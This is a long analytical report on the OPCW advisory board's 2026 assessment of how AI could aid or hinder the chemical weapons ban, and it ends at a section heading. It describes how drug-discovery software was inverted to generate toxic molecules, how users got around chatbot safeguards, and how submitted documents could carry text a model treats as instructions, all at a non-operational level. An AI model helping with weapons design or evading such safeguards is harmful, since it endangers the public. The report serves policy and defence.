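# The OPCW Scientific Advisory Board's Assessment of Artificial Intelligence and the Chemical Weapons Convention

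## The treaty, the advisory board and how the assessment was made

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. It took effect in 1997, and 193 countries have joined it as States Parties. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, carries it out. The OPCW's permanent staff, the Secretariat, check what governments report about their chemicals and send inspectors. In 2025 a working group of fifteen experts spent a year studying how artificial intelligence (AI) could affect this system, both by helping people who want chemical weapons and by helping inspectors. The OPCW published their findings in March 2026 as *Artificial Intelligence*, a 120-page report with sixteen recommendations.

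### A ban that turns on purpose

Article II of the Convention defines chemical weapons by their intended purpose rather than from a list. A toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its chemical action on life processes. Every toxic chemical, and every precursor (a starting material for making another chemical), counts as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and keeps to types and quantities that fit that purpose. The permitted purposes are peaceful activities such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against chemical weapons; military uses that do not depend on toxicity; and law enforcement.

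Chlorine, for example, is on none of the Convention's lists, and waterworks and plastics factories use it in bulk. It still becomes a chemical weapon as soon as someone sets out to injure people with it. By contrast, a defence laboratory may lawfully make a small amount of nerve agent to test a gas mask.

The Convention's three Schedules of toxic chemicals and precursors are narrower than its ban on chemical weapons. They determine what governments must declare and what inspectors routinely check. Schedule 1 lists chemicals that have little or no peaceful use and either have a history as weapons or closely resemble chemicals that do. Schedule 2 chemicals have some commercial uses, and industry makes many Schedule 3 chemicals in large amounts. States Parties can add entries, as they did in 2019. If AI software proposes a poisonous molecule that nobody has made before, anyone who makes it as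 a weapon breaks the ban, but the molecule may well be on no Schedule, in which case routine declarations will not reveal it.

### Declarations and inspections

The OPCW's *Summary of the First Meeting of the Scientific Advisory Board's Temporary Working Group* (2025) describes the verification system as Carolyn Browne, the OPCW's Director of Verification, explained it to the group in April 2025. The system relies on declarations, the regular reports that each State Party sends to the OPCW. They cover weapons stockpiles, old and abandoned weapons, plants that make, process or consume scheduled chemicals, and plants that handle other organic chemicals above certain thresholds. Governments also report national totals and cross-border transfers. Secretariat staff check each declaration for consistency, compare it with earlier ones, and compare exporters' figures with importers' figures, which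 often differ.

Inspectors visit a small share of the declared plants each year. The Secretariat picks some at random and others by risk, depending on the type of plant. The inspectors check that the declaration is accurate and complete and, at plants outside the Schedule 1 regime, that no Schedule 1 chemicals are present. The Secretariat may then ask the government for an explanation or a corrected declaration. The inspectors also train for two rarer tasks: challenge inspections, which one State Party can request on another's territory, and investigations of alleged use.

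Browne also told the group about weaknesses in the system. Almost a third of States Parties had not yet passed national laws to enforce their obligations, and she linked this to significant underreporting, especially by countries with sizeable chemical industries. Governments disagree about which chemicals and plants they have to declare. She also worried that better synthesis methods might let someone make a warfare agent in amounts below the declaration thresholds, which would put the whole Schedule-based approach in doubt.

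### Who advises whom

The Scientific Advisory Board is a panel of experts that advises the OPCW's Director-General and the States Parties on science and technology. Its chair in 2024, Günter Povoden, described its advice as objective, impartial and free from political influence, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at Its Thirty-Eighth Session* (2024). Members can still have ties to governments, and at least seven of the 24 who took part in that session worked for armed forces, defence ministries or state defence laboratories.

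When a subject needs more time than a yearly session allows, the Director-General can set up a temporary working group under the Board. The group reports to the Board, which advises the Director-General. He then responds in writing, as he did for the Board's April 2025 session (OPCW, 2025), and States Parties can draw on the advice in their discussions and decisions. *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, a presentation by the Board's secretary and the group's vice-chair (Hotchkiss and Mousannif, 2026), describes the AI group's analysis as purely scientific and technical, with political considerations left to the Director-General and the States Parties.

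### From the first workshop to the report

The Board had touched on the subject for a decade. In 2018 it recommended that the OPCW keep assessing AI and computational chemistry, and its 2022 workshop followed from that recommendation.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2022 | The Board holds a two-day workshop on AI in chemistry, including drug discovery, automation and synthesis planning |
| 22–23 April 2024 | The Director-General meets ten outside experts on AI, two of them Board members |
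| 27–31 May 2024 | The Board recommends a working group on AI |
| July 2024 | The Director-General tells the Executive Council, a smaller body of States Parties, that he will form one |
| 22–24 October 2024 | Morocco and the OPCW host a global conference in Rabat, with 190 participants representing 46 States Parties |
| 1 January 2025 | The group's one-year mandate begins |
| 9–11 April 2025 | First meeting, in The Hague |
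| 24–26 June 2025 | Second meeting, in Shanghai |
| 16–18 September 2025 | Third meeting, at the OPCW's Centre for Chemistry and Technology |
| December 2025 | Drafting meeting; the mandate ends on the 31st |
| March 2026 | The OPCW publishes the report |

The Director-General announced the group three months before the Rabat conference. He credited the Board's recommendation, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at Its Thirty-Ninth Session* (2025). The OPCW's *Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Chemical Safety and Security Management* (2025) nevertheless presents the group as building on the momentum of Rabat and earlier events. The 2025 workshop was a separate event for States Parties, which ended in Shanghai four days before the group met there.

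CBW Events' *OPCW institutional documents*, an index of OPCW papers, lists the report under 3 March 2026 and the press release under 11 March. The Board was not due to meet again until 5–8 May, so the published recommendations are the working group's own, and no State Party had agreed to them.

### How the group worked

Three of the group's fifteen members came from the Board. The OPCW counts the members as coming from 14 States Parties, apparently by nationality, since their listed workplaces are in 12 countries. More than half worked at universities. Catharina Müller-Buschbaum, a Board member from the consulting firm Accenture, chaired the group, and Hajar Mousannif of Cadi Ayyad University in Morocco was vice-chair. The European Union and the United States gave money, and China hosted the second meeting.

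The Director-General's terms of reference named six technical areas, which the group divided among four subgroups:

- Subgroup 1 took two areas: retrosynthesis (working backwards from a target molecule to simpler starting materials) together with synthesis prediction, and automated and remote production of chemicals.
- Subgroup 2 took the curation, protection and reliability of data.
- Subgroup 3 also took two: the prediction of chemical properties and spectra (a spectrum is the pattern an instrument records from a substance), and the combining of data from several sensors.
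- Subgroup 4 took simulation and training.

For each area, the members had to ask what had become possible, which obstacles remained, and what factors outside the technology might speed up or slow down its adoption. The whole group then considered wider questions, such as which signs might reveal misuse and which applications were mature enough for the OPCW.

Much of the group's information came from 26 presentations. Invited experts gave half of them, group members gave ten and Secretariat staff gave three. One of the invited experts, Bartosz Grzybowski, a chemist who spoke in Shanghai, sat on the Board. Between meetings, the members held video calls every two weeks. The OPCW describes the three meetings as gatherings of the full group, but the attendance lists include 13, 12 and 12 members. Matthew Gaunt of Cambridge and Jason Hein of the University of British Columbia, who presented their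 work on automated chemistry in April, are on neither of the later lists.

In September each subgroup's leader presented draft recommendations to the others. The chair, vice-chair and subgroup leaders planned to merge the texts at the December meeting, and the whole group agreed the findings and recommendations by consensus. Agreement among university chemists, an army officer and software vendors gives the conclusions some weight, but consensus also makes it hard to tell how strongly any member held a view or what they gave up to agree on the wording.

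The group reviewed published research, listened to people who build or use the technology, and formed a judgement about current and near-term developments, leaving out long-term speculation. It ran no experiments of its own. The closest it had to a test was the work of Mariella Steinöcker of the Vienna University of Technology, who had tried several AI-generated synthesis routes in the laboratory for her master's thesis, with mixed results. Evidence of this kind can show what the tools did in 2025 and what specialists expected next, but it isn't enough to measure how much AI improves anyone's chance of making a weapon. It also becomes outdated quickly, and the group concluded that no single assessment would stay sufficient.

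### What the group heard

Müller-Buschbaum made the most confident statement on record in early April 2025, before the first meeting. He told the Board that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can generate a route for making a specific chemical and that automated equipment can then produce it, so the entire process can run without human intervention.

A week later her own group, Subgroup 1, was more careful. It called retrosynthesis "largely a solved problem" but did not regard autonomous synthesis in remote laboratories as reliable. The evidence it had supported this caution. Stanisław Jastrzębski of molecule.one, a company that sells synthesis-planning software, estimated that 30 to 50 per cent of chemical reactions fail. At a 30 per cent failure rate, a robot carrying out a five-step synthesis would finish only about one time in six, assuming each step fails independently.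 Gaunt thought that truly predictive models of chemistry were still decades away.

The OPCW's *Summary of the Second Meeting of the Scientific Advisory Board's Temporary Working Group* (2025) shows that by June the subgroup had also qualified its view of the software. The publicly available tools it reviewed mostly led users to routes already published. Assessing a new route still took deep human expertise, and only laboratory work could confirm the properties of a newly proposed molecule. Grzybowski explained these limits by comparing chemistry with chess. A chess program chooses among fewer than 15 well-defined moves, he said, while chemistry has more than 100,000 types of reaction, and whether one works depends on the molecules involved. Software cannot learn this from journals alone, because chemists seldom publish failed reactions.

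In September the subgroup considered laboratory work. Making and handling toxic chemicals still required substantial human work because of cost, safety and the difficulty of scaling up, and this limited the immediate risk of misuse, according to the OPCW's *Summary of the Third Meeting of the Scientific Advisory Board's Temporary Working Group* (2025). In April the members had asked whether a program could propose a synthesis route. By September they were asking whether a person could carry it out, so their view of the software may not have changed. The report's findings on risk depend heavily on whether a person could carry out the route.

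### Industry members and their interests

Michael Kuiper of Google DeepMind led Subgroup 1. Arthur Li came from Chemical.AI, which makes retrosynthesis software. Molly Strausbaugh came from CAS, a division of the American Chemical Society. CAS curates chemical data and had launched a synthesis-planning product with molecule.one. Müller-Buschbaum worked for Accenture, which sells technology consulting. Google DeepMind and Chemical.AI also each supplied an invited speaker.

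People in these jobs know things that outsiders would struggle to find out. Joana Iljazi, the Google DeepMind speaker, described how her team looks for chemical-weapons risks in new models by deliberately attacking the models and testing them against set limits, and how it adds safeguards. Strausbaugh could explain how an organisation keeps a very large chemical database reliable.

Some members' employers also have a stake in the group's advice. The group recommended that the OPCW keep a list of synthesis-planning vendors, which would include Chemical.AI, and encourage them to govern their platforms actively. It also recommended that the Secretariat acquire AI systems, which would mean business for firms like Accenture. The published membership list gives affiliations but no financial interests. The meeting summaries contain no sign that the vendors played down the dangers, and Ning Xia of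 Chemical.AI used his own company's software to show how AI could make it harder to control starting materials. But a vendor gains when its product looks powerful, and it may prefer persuasion to regulation. Another possible reason for the mild approach to vendors is that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI.

### The group's own use of AI

The members used AI to prepare the report and disclosed this in an annex. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, combined contributions from different members into draft text and kept the working documents consistent over several months. The image generator Nano Banana produced first versions of illustrations, which people then redrew or restyled. Human experts supplied the domain knowledge, controlled quality and made the final decisions.

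The OPCW's annex says this combination produced better results than people or AI could have achieved alone, but it gives no comparison to support this. It also does not identify the passages Claude drafted, so readers cannot check whether Claude's summaries left out or softened anything a member had written.

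## Judging how far AI could help someone make a chemical weapon

Someone who wants a chemical weapon has to choose a chemical, plan how to make it, obtain the materials, make it, produce enough of it and deliver it. The working group saw AI helping most with the first two stages, which can be done entirely on a computer. The later stages need materials, equipment and people who can handle poisons. The group warned that AI and automated laboratories may reduce the need for skilled people in those stages too, but it had much less evidence for this.

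### Choosing a chemical

Fabio Urbina and his colleagues published the best-known experiment on this stage in March 2022. The organisers of an arms control conference in Switzerland had asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company that uses AI to look for new drugs, to speak about how people could misuse its technology. The company's software normally avoids toxic molecules, but Urbina's team made it favour them. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) reports that the software then proposed 40,000 molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic, and Tech Brew's *Drug discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022) reports that this took under six hours. The proposed molecules included a known nerve agent, and the software rated some of the new ones as more toxic.

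The study showed that people with ordinary drug-discovery software could quickly misuse it. Urbina and his colleagues admitted that they had never thought of this before the invitation. But nobody made or tested any of the molecules, so their toxicity remained a prediction, and a weapon needs other properties too. The nerve agent in the output suggests that the predictions were not arbitrary, but it also means that some of the results were already known to chemists. A month later von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, dismissed the "unreasonable spectre" of AI inventing chemical warfare agents when the world already had enough of them.

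The OPCW report goes further than the 2022 study, warning that public tools for predicting chemical properties may let people with little training in chemistry screen large numbers of molecules without traceable laboratory work. However, Subgroup 1 had noted in June that software that generates relatives of known agents usually produces sets so large and vague that analysts struggle to rank the threats, according to the OPCW's *Summary of the Second Meeting* (2025). A weapon maker would have the same trouble, and could rank the candidates only by making and testing dangerous substances. That favours a state with laboratories over a small group, which would find it easier to copy a known agent.

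### Planning the synthesis

Retrosynthesis software learns from databases of published reactions, which list the ingredients and products of each reaction. Some programs extract general rules from these records, while others use neural networks to predict the ingredients directly from the product. Given a target molecule, the program proposes a reaction that could produce it, then treats the ingredients of that reaction as new targets. It repeats this until it reaches chemicals that suppliers sell, and it ranks the routes it has found.

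Ning Xia of Chemical.AI showed the group his company's software producing ten routes to well-known nerve agents, along with 30 similar molecules, in half a minute. He thought such software could perform well for syntheses of up to ten steps but still struggled with longer ones.

A proposed route is only a prediction that each reaction will work, based on data that include few failures. Even familiar reactions are unreliable. Stanisław Jastrzębski of molecule.one cited a paper from the drug company Merck in which 35 per cent of attempts at one common type of reaction failed. The program also doesn't account for the user's equipment or skill, or the purity of the purchased ingredients.

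The group's nearest thing to a test was Steinöcker's thesis on what non-state groups could do with AI and a simple laboratory. The OPCW's *Summary of the Third Meeting* (2025) describes how she had six programs propose routes to two precursors. She assessed the 34 routes they produced for feasibility, safety, cost and the skill required, and tried four in the laboratory. Some reactions gave the intended product. Others failed because she could not reproduce the result, because the technical standard was too low or because the AI's suggestion was wrong. Most worryingly, she judged that several of the 34 routes needed only basic laboratory skills. But she had chosen the precursors partly because they were easy to make, and four attempts by a trained chemist cannot give a success rate for untrained people or for finished agents.

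The gap between a proposed route and a working one can close. In 2017 a program from Bartosz Grzybowski's research group, which combined AI with detailed chemical rules, planned routes to several difficult drug molecules, and chemists then confirmed them in the laboratory. The evidence supports the working group's conclusion that planning tools can lower the technical barriers to finding a viable route and reduce the time it takes.

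### Obtaining the materials

Planning software affects this stage indirectly, by suggesting other starting materials. Grzybowski gave the group an example from the illegal drug trade, in which an algorithm took 15 minutes to map the ways of making one synthetic opioid. Those routes involved about 350 chemicals, of which the United States regulated 13.

Even if AI suggests more possible ingredients, a buyer must still find a supplier, give a plausible reason for the purchase and take delivery, and many of the alternatives may lead to worse synthesis routes. AI therefore weakens controls that depend on a fixed list of chemicals more than it weakens a supplier's ability to notice a suspicious customer. Remote laboratories make it possible to avoid buying chemicals at all, which makes such a customer harder to notice.

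### Making it in someone else's laboratory

Cloud laboratories change who can use a laboratory by letting customers submit instructions through a website. The provider's machines carry out the work at its own site, day and night. Customers may subscribe, pay for each use or get access through their university or employer. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the next experiment based on earlier results, so a chemist need not decide on every change of temperature or ingredient. One facility can do both if it lets remote users set a goal and uses software to choose the experiments for reaching it.

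Neither cloud laboratories nor self-driving laboratories are common. RAND, an American research institute, identified 15 cloud laboratory organisations in 2025, according to the OPCW. *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem* (Brockmann, Héau and Maletta, 2025) reports that the first cloud laboratories appeared in the United States and the United Kingdom, followed by China, Canada and Singapore. Self-driving laboratories are mostly research systems, although developers are moving from custom-built machines to standard modules. Jason Hein, who builds them, told the group that they suited shared, specialised facilities and would not become ordinary laboratory equipment.

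Governments and suppliers look for weapons work partly by watching who buys chemicals and equipment. A cloud laboratory's customer may buy neither, because all they need is an account and a file of instructions. The provider orders stock for all its customers at once, so its purchases look like those of any busy research company. The working group therefore concluded that watching purchases may give only a partial picture. The provider's own records of who logged in and what they asked for would fill in the rest, but those records may go unchecked because new companies in this field often know little about export controls.

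Brockmann and colleagues expect such services to help most weapons programmes only with specific steps. They add that weak screening may not deter a determined customer who can hide their identity and intentions. But a weapon maker would need the provider to make the substance in quantity and send it out, whereas researchers use these laboratories largely to obtain data.

### Scaling up and delivering it

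Grzybowski's group has developed software that classifies reactions by whether they suit production in grams, kilograms or tonnes and estimates what a whole process would cost. This helps a planner reject routes that work only in a flask. The software doesn't build the plant or protect its workers, and the OPCW's chapter on synthesis gives no example of AI doing either.

The OPCW report's two chapters on misuse do not cover delivery. Its introduction lists the malicious use of automated weapon systems among the security concerns but does not analyse it. The group therefore assessed how AI affects making a toxic chemical, which is only part of making a weapon.

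### Whether AI replaces tacit knowledge

The group's central claim about risk is that AI and automation reduce the need for tacit knowledge, the practical skill gained by working in a laboratory. It argues that in the past, making nerve agents illicitly required experience in troubleshooting, optimising and scaling up reactions, as well as materials and equipment. AI now helps people find routes, select ingredients and optimise conditions, and automated laboratories can then carry out the work, so less depends on the person's skill.

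Only optimisation appears in both the list of skills and the list of things AI can do. Chemists publish their routes, and the software learned from them, so route-finding was never mainly tacit knowledge. They record far less about what to do when a reaction goes wrong. So although the planning tools are impressive, they lend little support to the claim about practical skill, which rests mostly on automation.

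The group did hear of two cases in which automated systems helped inexperienced people make chemicals. Hein's team built an automated reactor that warned its user of problems, such as an ingredient being added too fast, and a first-year undergraduate used it to complete a complex synthesis. Luke Rogers of On Demand Pharmaceuticals, an American company that makes medicines close to where patients need them, described a system that guides non-experts through production step by step. The company is adding cameras to check that users have the right materials.

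In both cases, specialists had first built their expertise into the equipment. The members who questioned Rogers noted that his tool made synthesis more accessible, but that the initial design and formulation still required expertise. A weapon maker would need either someone to do the same preparatory work for a nerve agent or a system flexible enough not to require it.

The strongest evidence against the claim is Subgroup 1's judgement in September 2025 that the need for skilled people limited the immediate risk. The published chapter on synthesis omits this judgement and describes the barriers as historical. The two positions are compatible if the September judgement was about the present and the final report is about where automation is heading, but someone who read only the report would not learn how the members judged the current risk.

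Based on the evidence the group collected, materials, handling and scale-up were still the main barriers in 2025, and the claim about tacit knowledge is best read as a forecast. Arnold and Mauroni (2026), in *Possible Is Not Plausible*, argue that nightmare scenarios have hijacked policy on unconventional weapons in general. Each part of the forecast already exists somewhere, so it isn't a nightmare scenario, but nobody showed the group all the parts working together on a toxic product.

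### General-purpose models

Most of this evidence concerns specialised chemistry software. The OPCW report contains little more than two passing mentions of how the large language models behind chatbots could be misused. It states that people can use these models in ways that undermine the Convention, and it describes a concern of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that general-purpose models may make chemical weapons easier to design.

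According to the OPCW's *Summary of the First Meeting* (2025), Joana Iljazi of Google DeepMind told the members in April 2025 that the leading models already beat expert-level scores on graduate-level science questions and that meaningful improvements were arriving within weeks. Several members worried that the models could help people make or buy chemical weapons, especially when several models work together. They discussed cases in which users had got around models' safeguards. Iljazi and others said the safeguards on newer models were harder to get around but still had gaps. The members also discussed whether existing tests could keep up with changing threats.

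These models matter to the dispute about tacit knowledge because a user whose experiment has failed can describe what happened and ask what to try next, which isn't possible with a route planner. Exam questions do not measure how much that helps. A better test is to give two groups of novices the same practical task, with the model available to only one group, and compare how many succeed. The OPCW's findings on synthesis and misuse cite no chemical-weapons test results from AI developers or government institutes, so they leave the effect of general-purpose models largely unexamined.

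A RAND study of biological software, *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), tested whether seven AI agents, language models that can operate other software, could choose and run specialised programs. The agents managed the first steps, which could lower the expertise that a malicious user needs. If agents can do the same with chemistry software, such a user would not need to know how to use a retrosynthesis program. The study did not test whether anyone could make anything. *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs* (Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini, 2026) calls a robust research agenda on such questions essential.

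### Safeguards that vendors could adopt

The working group identified three measures for companies that sell synthesis-planning tools. It drew them partly from a study of biological AI models and acknowledged that it was reasoning by analogy.

Under the first approach, a vendor checks who its users are, where they work and why they want access. These checks would delay students, independent researchers and small new companies, who have the least paperwork to show. The checks would also miss an established chemist with bad intentions, or someone using another person's identity.

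The second measure is screening, in which the software blocks requests for prohibited or especially dangerous chemicals. Here too, only the vendor sees the attempt. Toxicologists, pesticide developers and defence laboratories would trigger the block in their normal work, as would OPCW staff if they used the tools to study threats. A filter based on a list would miss new poisons, and one based on predicted toxicity would be wrong whenever the prediction was.

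The third approach is to test a model for dangerous abilities before release. The developer, or an outside evaluator with access, sees the results. A program that predicts toxicity to keep medicines safe might well fail such a test, because its useful ability is also the dangerous one. Testers can also miss what a model will do once users have modified it or connected it to other software.

All of this depends on users reaching the tool through its vendor. But some capable programs are open-source, so anyone can download and run them on a private computer. The vendor then sees no requests, and the software leaves no query log for anyone else to examine.

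Recommendation 4 is that the Secretariat keep an up-to-date list of vendors, with special attention to platforms that the public can use without verification, and make these companies aware of the risks. The Secretariat could use the list to see which safeguards exist and where they are missing. Because the list wouldn't flag individual users, it wouldn't affect innocent ones, but it also couldn't reveal who is misusing a tool. As worded, the recommendation covers synthesis planning and related chemistry software, so it might leave out general-purpose chatbots. The group did not say whether the list should be public. It probably shouldn't be, because it would help people who want to misuse these tools find ones that don't verify users.

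Two other recommendations involve the people who build the technology. Recommendation 2 is that the OPCW should formally monitor automated laboratories and develop its own ability to assess them, through contact with developers, regular technical reviews and practical exercises. Of the four recommendations on misuse, this one would do most to settle the dispute about tacit knowledge, if the exercises include people without laboratory experience. Recommendation 5 is to form partnerships with AI developers, chemists, publishers and journals. The case for these partnerships is that Urbina and his colleagues had worked on drug discovery for decades without thinking about misuse until someone asked them to.

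### Four signs of misuse

In Recommendation 6, the group asked the OPCW to develop a list of signs that national authorities could use to recognise the misuse of AI, perhaps through workshops with experts from States Parties. The group gave four examples.

| Possible sign | Who could observe it | Innocent work that would trigger it | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring or making scheduled or toxic chemicals, or new relatives of them, without a legitimate context | Suppliers, customs officers, police | Research on pesticides, medicines or protective equipment with incomplete paperwork | Planning that stays on a computer |
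| Unusual patterns of queries on synthesis platforms | The platform's operator | A chemist starting a new project, or a toxicologist | Software run locally, which leaves no query log |
| Anonymised connections for sensitive queries | The platform's operator | Companies hiding their research from competitors | People who use an ordinary account |
| Rapid prototyping of new precursors or intermediates | Platform operators and cloud laboratories | Drug discovery, which works this way routinely | Known agents made by known routes |

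Only private companies are likely to see three of the four signs, but the list is meant for governments. It will do little unless companies have someone to report the signs to and a reason to report them. Urbina and his colleagues suggested a hotline to the authorities in 2022, according to King's College London, but Recommendation 6 contains no such channel.

The OPCW report also describes the first sign differently in its findings and its recommendation. The findings refer to queries and design requests, which a platform could notice, while the recommendation refers to acquiring or making chemicals. The second version is more useful to the police, but it is hardly a sign of AI misuse, because acquiring or making the chemicals would be suspicious whether or not the person had used AI.

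False alarms would be a serious problem. Suppose, for illustration, that one user in 100,000 is planning a weapon, and that a warning system catches 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag about 1,100 innocent users for every real planner it caught. One warning sign therefore justifies at most a question to the customer, though several together would be stronger evidence. The group also counted honest mistakes as misuse. The treaty defines weapons by their purpose, so an accident with a toxic product does not breach it and calls for safety advice. The authorities would need to separate accidents from deliberate misuse early.

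The group's source for the first and last signs is a review of AI and synthetic biology, which it also cites for the claim that automation removes the need for skill. Comparing biology with chemistry is reasonable for software, since a biologist and a chemist can misuse a design program in much the same way. The comparison is weaker for production, because a pathogen multiplies and a small sample can be enough, while a chemical weapon maker has to produce every gram. Purchases, equipment and waste should therefore remain more revealing in chemistry than in biology, even as more of the planning is done on computers.

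## Using AI to check declarations and identify chemicals

Governments already tell the OPCW about part of the world's chemical trade in their declarations, but the Secretariat cannot easily search what they send. About 90 States Parties submit declarations, in any of six official languages. Nearly a third of them use non-standard formats, such as printed pages, handwriting or assorted electronic files, which staff have to type in. Declarations can range from half a page to more than 2,000 pages. The work is slow and prone to copying errors, according to the OPCW report. The archives are in worse condition because some records exist only on paper and some older scans are hard to read or lack useful labels.

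In Recommendation 7, the working group asks the Secretariat to build or buy an AI system that would turn old and new declarations into one searchable database.

### From paper to database

A declaration would pass through six steps:

1. Software converts the page or file into machine-readable text, and the Secretariat keeps the original.
2. The software translates the text into English, and someone with professional command of both languages checks it. Chemical names are a particular difficulty, because one compound can have several names even within a language.
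3. The software extracts the relevant details, such as the chemical and the quantity, and puts them into fixed fields, so that staff can compare them with the country's earlier declarations.
4. An expert compares the extracted record with the original, edits it where necessary and approves it.
5. The database stores the record with a log of when the declaration arrived, who checked each step and who has opened it since.
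6. Staff search by meaning as well as by exact words, so a query about "organophosphorus chemical weapons" can also find entries about "nerve agents".

The time saved depends mostly on how thoroughly experts review the software's output. A reviewer who checks every figure in a 2,000-page declaration may not finish much sooner than a typist would, while one who skims will approve some of the software's mistakes. The group gives no estimate of the time saved, but it warns that similar systems elsewhere needed a large initial investment in training data, testing and staff.

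A cheaper remedy for new declarations would be to persuade the remaining governments, about 30, to use a standard format, but this wouldn't help with archived declarations. Neither remedy would reveal chemicals that a government never declares, unless a trading partner declares its side of the same shipment.

### Rules borrowed from nuclear inspectors

The group took much of this design from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries keep nuclear material in peaceful use. The IAEA also receives reports in many formats, some on paper. Paul Schneeweiss of the IAEA told the group in September 2025 that an extraction tool helps staff enter these reports and that a person verifies the result. According to the OPCW's summary of the meeting, he saw AI's potential in doing easy tasks more efficiently, not in exceeding human abilities.

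The IAEA keeps the text exactly as declared, so the software must preserve even a figure that looks like a mistake. A declaration is a government's formal statement, and silently correcting it would replace it with someone else's guess and might erase an inconsistency that an analyst needs to see. This rule is harder to follow when translating than when copying a number, because choosing an English name for a chemical involves some interpretation. Reviewers therefore need the original beside every record.

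The software gives the extracted data a confidence score, which estimates how likely its reading is to be correct. Reviewers can start with the low scores. Incorrect readings can also get high scores, so the scores need testing. The group recommends checking the system against documents whose contents are known and setting an error rate that would trigger a wider review.

At the IAEA, people make every decision that matters for verification, and the group wants the OPCW to follow the same rule. Hotchkiss and Mousannif also put human control first among their conclusions. The IAEA runs its tools on an "air-gapped" system, one with no connection to outside networks. The OPCW already handles sensitive data this way.

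The group concluded from the IAEA's experience with quality control that the OPCW should begin with a pilot. The Secretariat would process a limited set of declarations under close supervision and expand the system as trust in its performance grew. A pilot would also provide data on error rates and time savings, which the published summary of Schneeweiss's talk does not include.

### A gap of two tonnes

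Suppose Country A declares that it exported 12 tonnes of a scheduled chemical to Country B, and Country B declares that it imported 10 tonnes. The software matches the two entries by chemical, year and trading partner, and flags the 2-tonne difference for a member of staff. AI helps by getting both numbers into the database. The subtraction doesn't need AI, and staff already make such comparisons.

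The software can also misread figures. If Country B wrote 12 and the software read a smudged 2 as a 0, the apparent gap between the declarations doesn't exist. A false match is worse. If Country B wrote 10 and the software recorded 12, the two declarations would wrongly appear to agree. Someone will probably catch a false gap when they check the flagged record against the original page. A false match raises no flag, so the Secretariat would need to recheck a random sample of unflagged records.

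A real gap may still have an innocent explanation. The shipment may have left in December and arrived in January, or one government may have reported the weight of a whole mixture and the other only the scheduled chemical in it. Even if 2 tonnes did go missing, the figures would not show who has them or why, and the Convention's ban depends on purpose. It is sensible to check both original declarations and then ask both governments about the difference.

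Browne, the Director of Verification, told the group that a pilot project was exploring the use of blockchain for these discrepancies. A blockchain is a shared record whose earlier entries are hard to change without anyone noticing. It could preserve what each side reported but not show which side was right. Browne stressed that such tools would support existing procedures and would not expand the Secretariat's mandate, according to the OPCW's summary of the first meeting.

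### Confidential data and wider uses

Declarations contain commercial and security secrets, and the Convention has an annex on protecting them. The group wants any AI system that handles declarations to work within the air gap, preferably on the OPCW's own premises but possibly in a highly secure private cloud. This isolation keeps an outside AI company from capturing what staff type or upload.

Even an offline system has to screen its inputs, because a submitted document could contain text that a language model treats as an instruction. Staff with too much access are another risk, and a searchable database increases it because one query could retrieve what used to take days to find in an archive. The group therefore calls for strict access controls and a complete log. Confidentiality rules also limit which statistics the OPCW can publish. It could report the total trade in Schedule 2 chemicals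 for a year, for example, but not how much of each chemical a particular country produced.

In Recommendation 8, the group advises the Secretariat to review its verification practices and identify where else AI could help. It suggests using AI to look for anomalies in declarations, analyse satellite images and other public information, and prepare risk assessments. Checking the terrain and access roads in satellite images before an inspection is the easiest of these uses to defend, because inspectors will soon see the site for themselves.

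Using AI to decide which plants look suspicious would be much more contentious. Browne said that States Parties did not agree on how to define risk or apply it to inspections, and that classified data also limited the use of AI. A program that ranked plants would have to use a definition of risk that not all States Parties accept. It would also have few confirmed violations to learn from, so it would mostly flag unusual plants, whether or not they were violating the Convention.

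### Identifying a substance with no reference entry

To identify a chemical, an instrument measures a sample's spectrum, and software compares it with a library of spectra from known substances. A mass spectrometer, for example, breaks molecules into fragments and records their masses, which together form a recognisable pattern. Library matching works well for known industrial chemicals in controlled conditions. But a conventional library contains only spectra of substances already measured. If a substance isn't in the library, the software may find no match, or it may return the closest entry, which is a different chemical.

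AI can approach this problem from two directions. In forward modelling, a program predicts a molecule's spectrum from its structure, using a relationship learned from substances for which chemists know both. Analysts can then build a library of predicted spectra for molecules that nobody has made, and compare a sample with those as well. These programs are orders of magnitude faster than traditional quantum mechanical calculations, which makes libraries of millions of molecules practical. However, this method can identify a molecule only if a person or program has already included it in the library.

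Inverse modelling starts with the measured spectrum and proposes structures that could have produced it, so it needs no such list. Teodoro Laino of IBM Research Europe described one method to the group. His team first trains a model on simulated infrared spectra, which are plentiful, and then refines it with scarcer real measurements. The team has extended the method to combine infrared data with other types of spectra. Different molecules can produce very similar spectra, so the result is best treated as a list of candidates. Forward modelling can help narrow the list by predicting a spectrum for each candidate to compare with the sample's.

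These methods matter most for the nerve agents covered by the four entries added to Schedule 1 in 2020, because little public information about them exists. The OPCW needs to know their physical properties to choose detectors and protective equipment. Vapour pressure, for example, indicates how readily a substance evaporates and therefore how likely people are to inhale it. AI could estimate these properties, compare them with those of well-studied agents and give a first indication of whether existing safety procedures are adequate.

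Predictions are valuable where data are lacking, but the lack of data also makes them hard to check. The OPCW report cites a 2018 study by Thomas Luechtefeld and colleagues in which software averaged 87 per cent balanced accuracy across nine toxicity tests, while repeated animal tests agreed with each other 81 per cent of the time on average. That is impressive for screening ordinary chemicals, but the average covers 190,000 of them and is a poor guide to accuracy for a rare family with few measurements. If a model underestimated how readily an agent evaporates, inspectors might choose too little protection. Until laboratories have checked the predictions, inspectors would do better to use them to add precautions than to drop any.

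In Recommendation 9, the group asks the Secretariat to evaluate existing models for analysing spectra and combining sensors, and to develop new ones where necessary. It suggests workshops where the OPCW's Designated Laboratories, the outside laboratories approved to analyse samples, could help compare the models' predictions with reference materials.

### The AI Research Challenge

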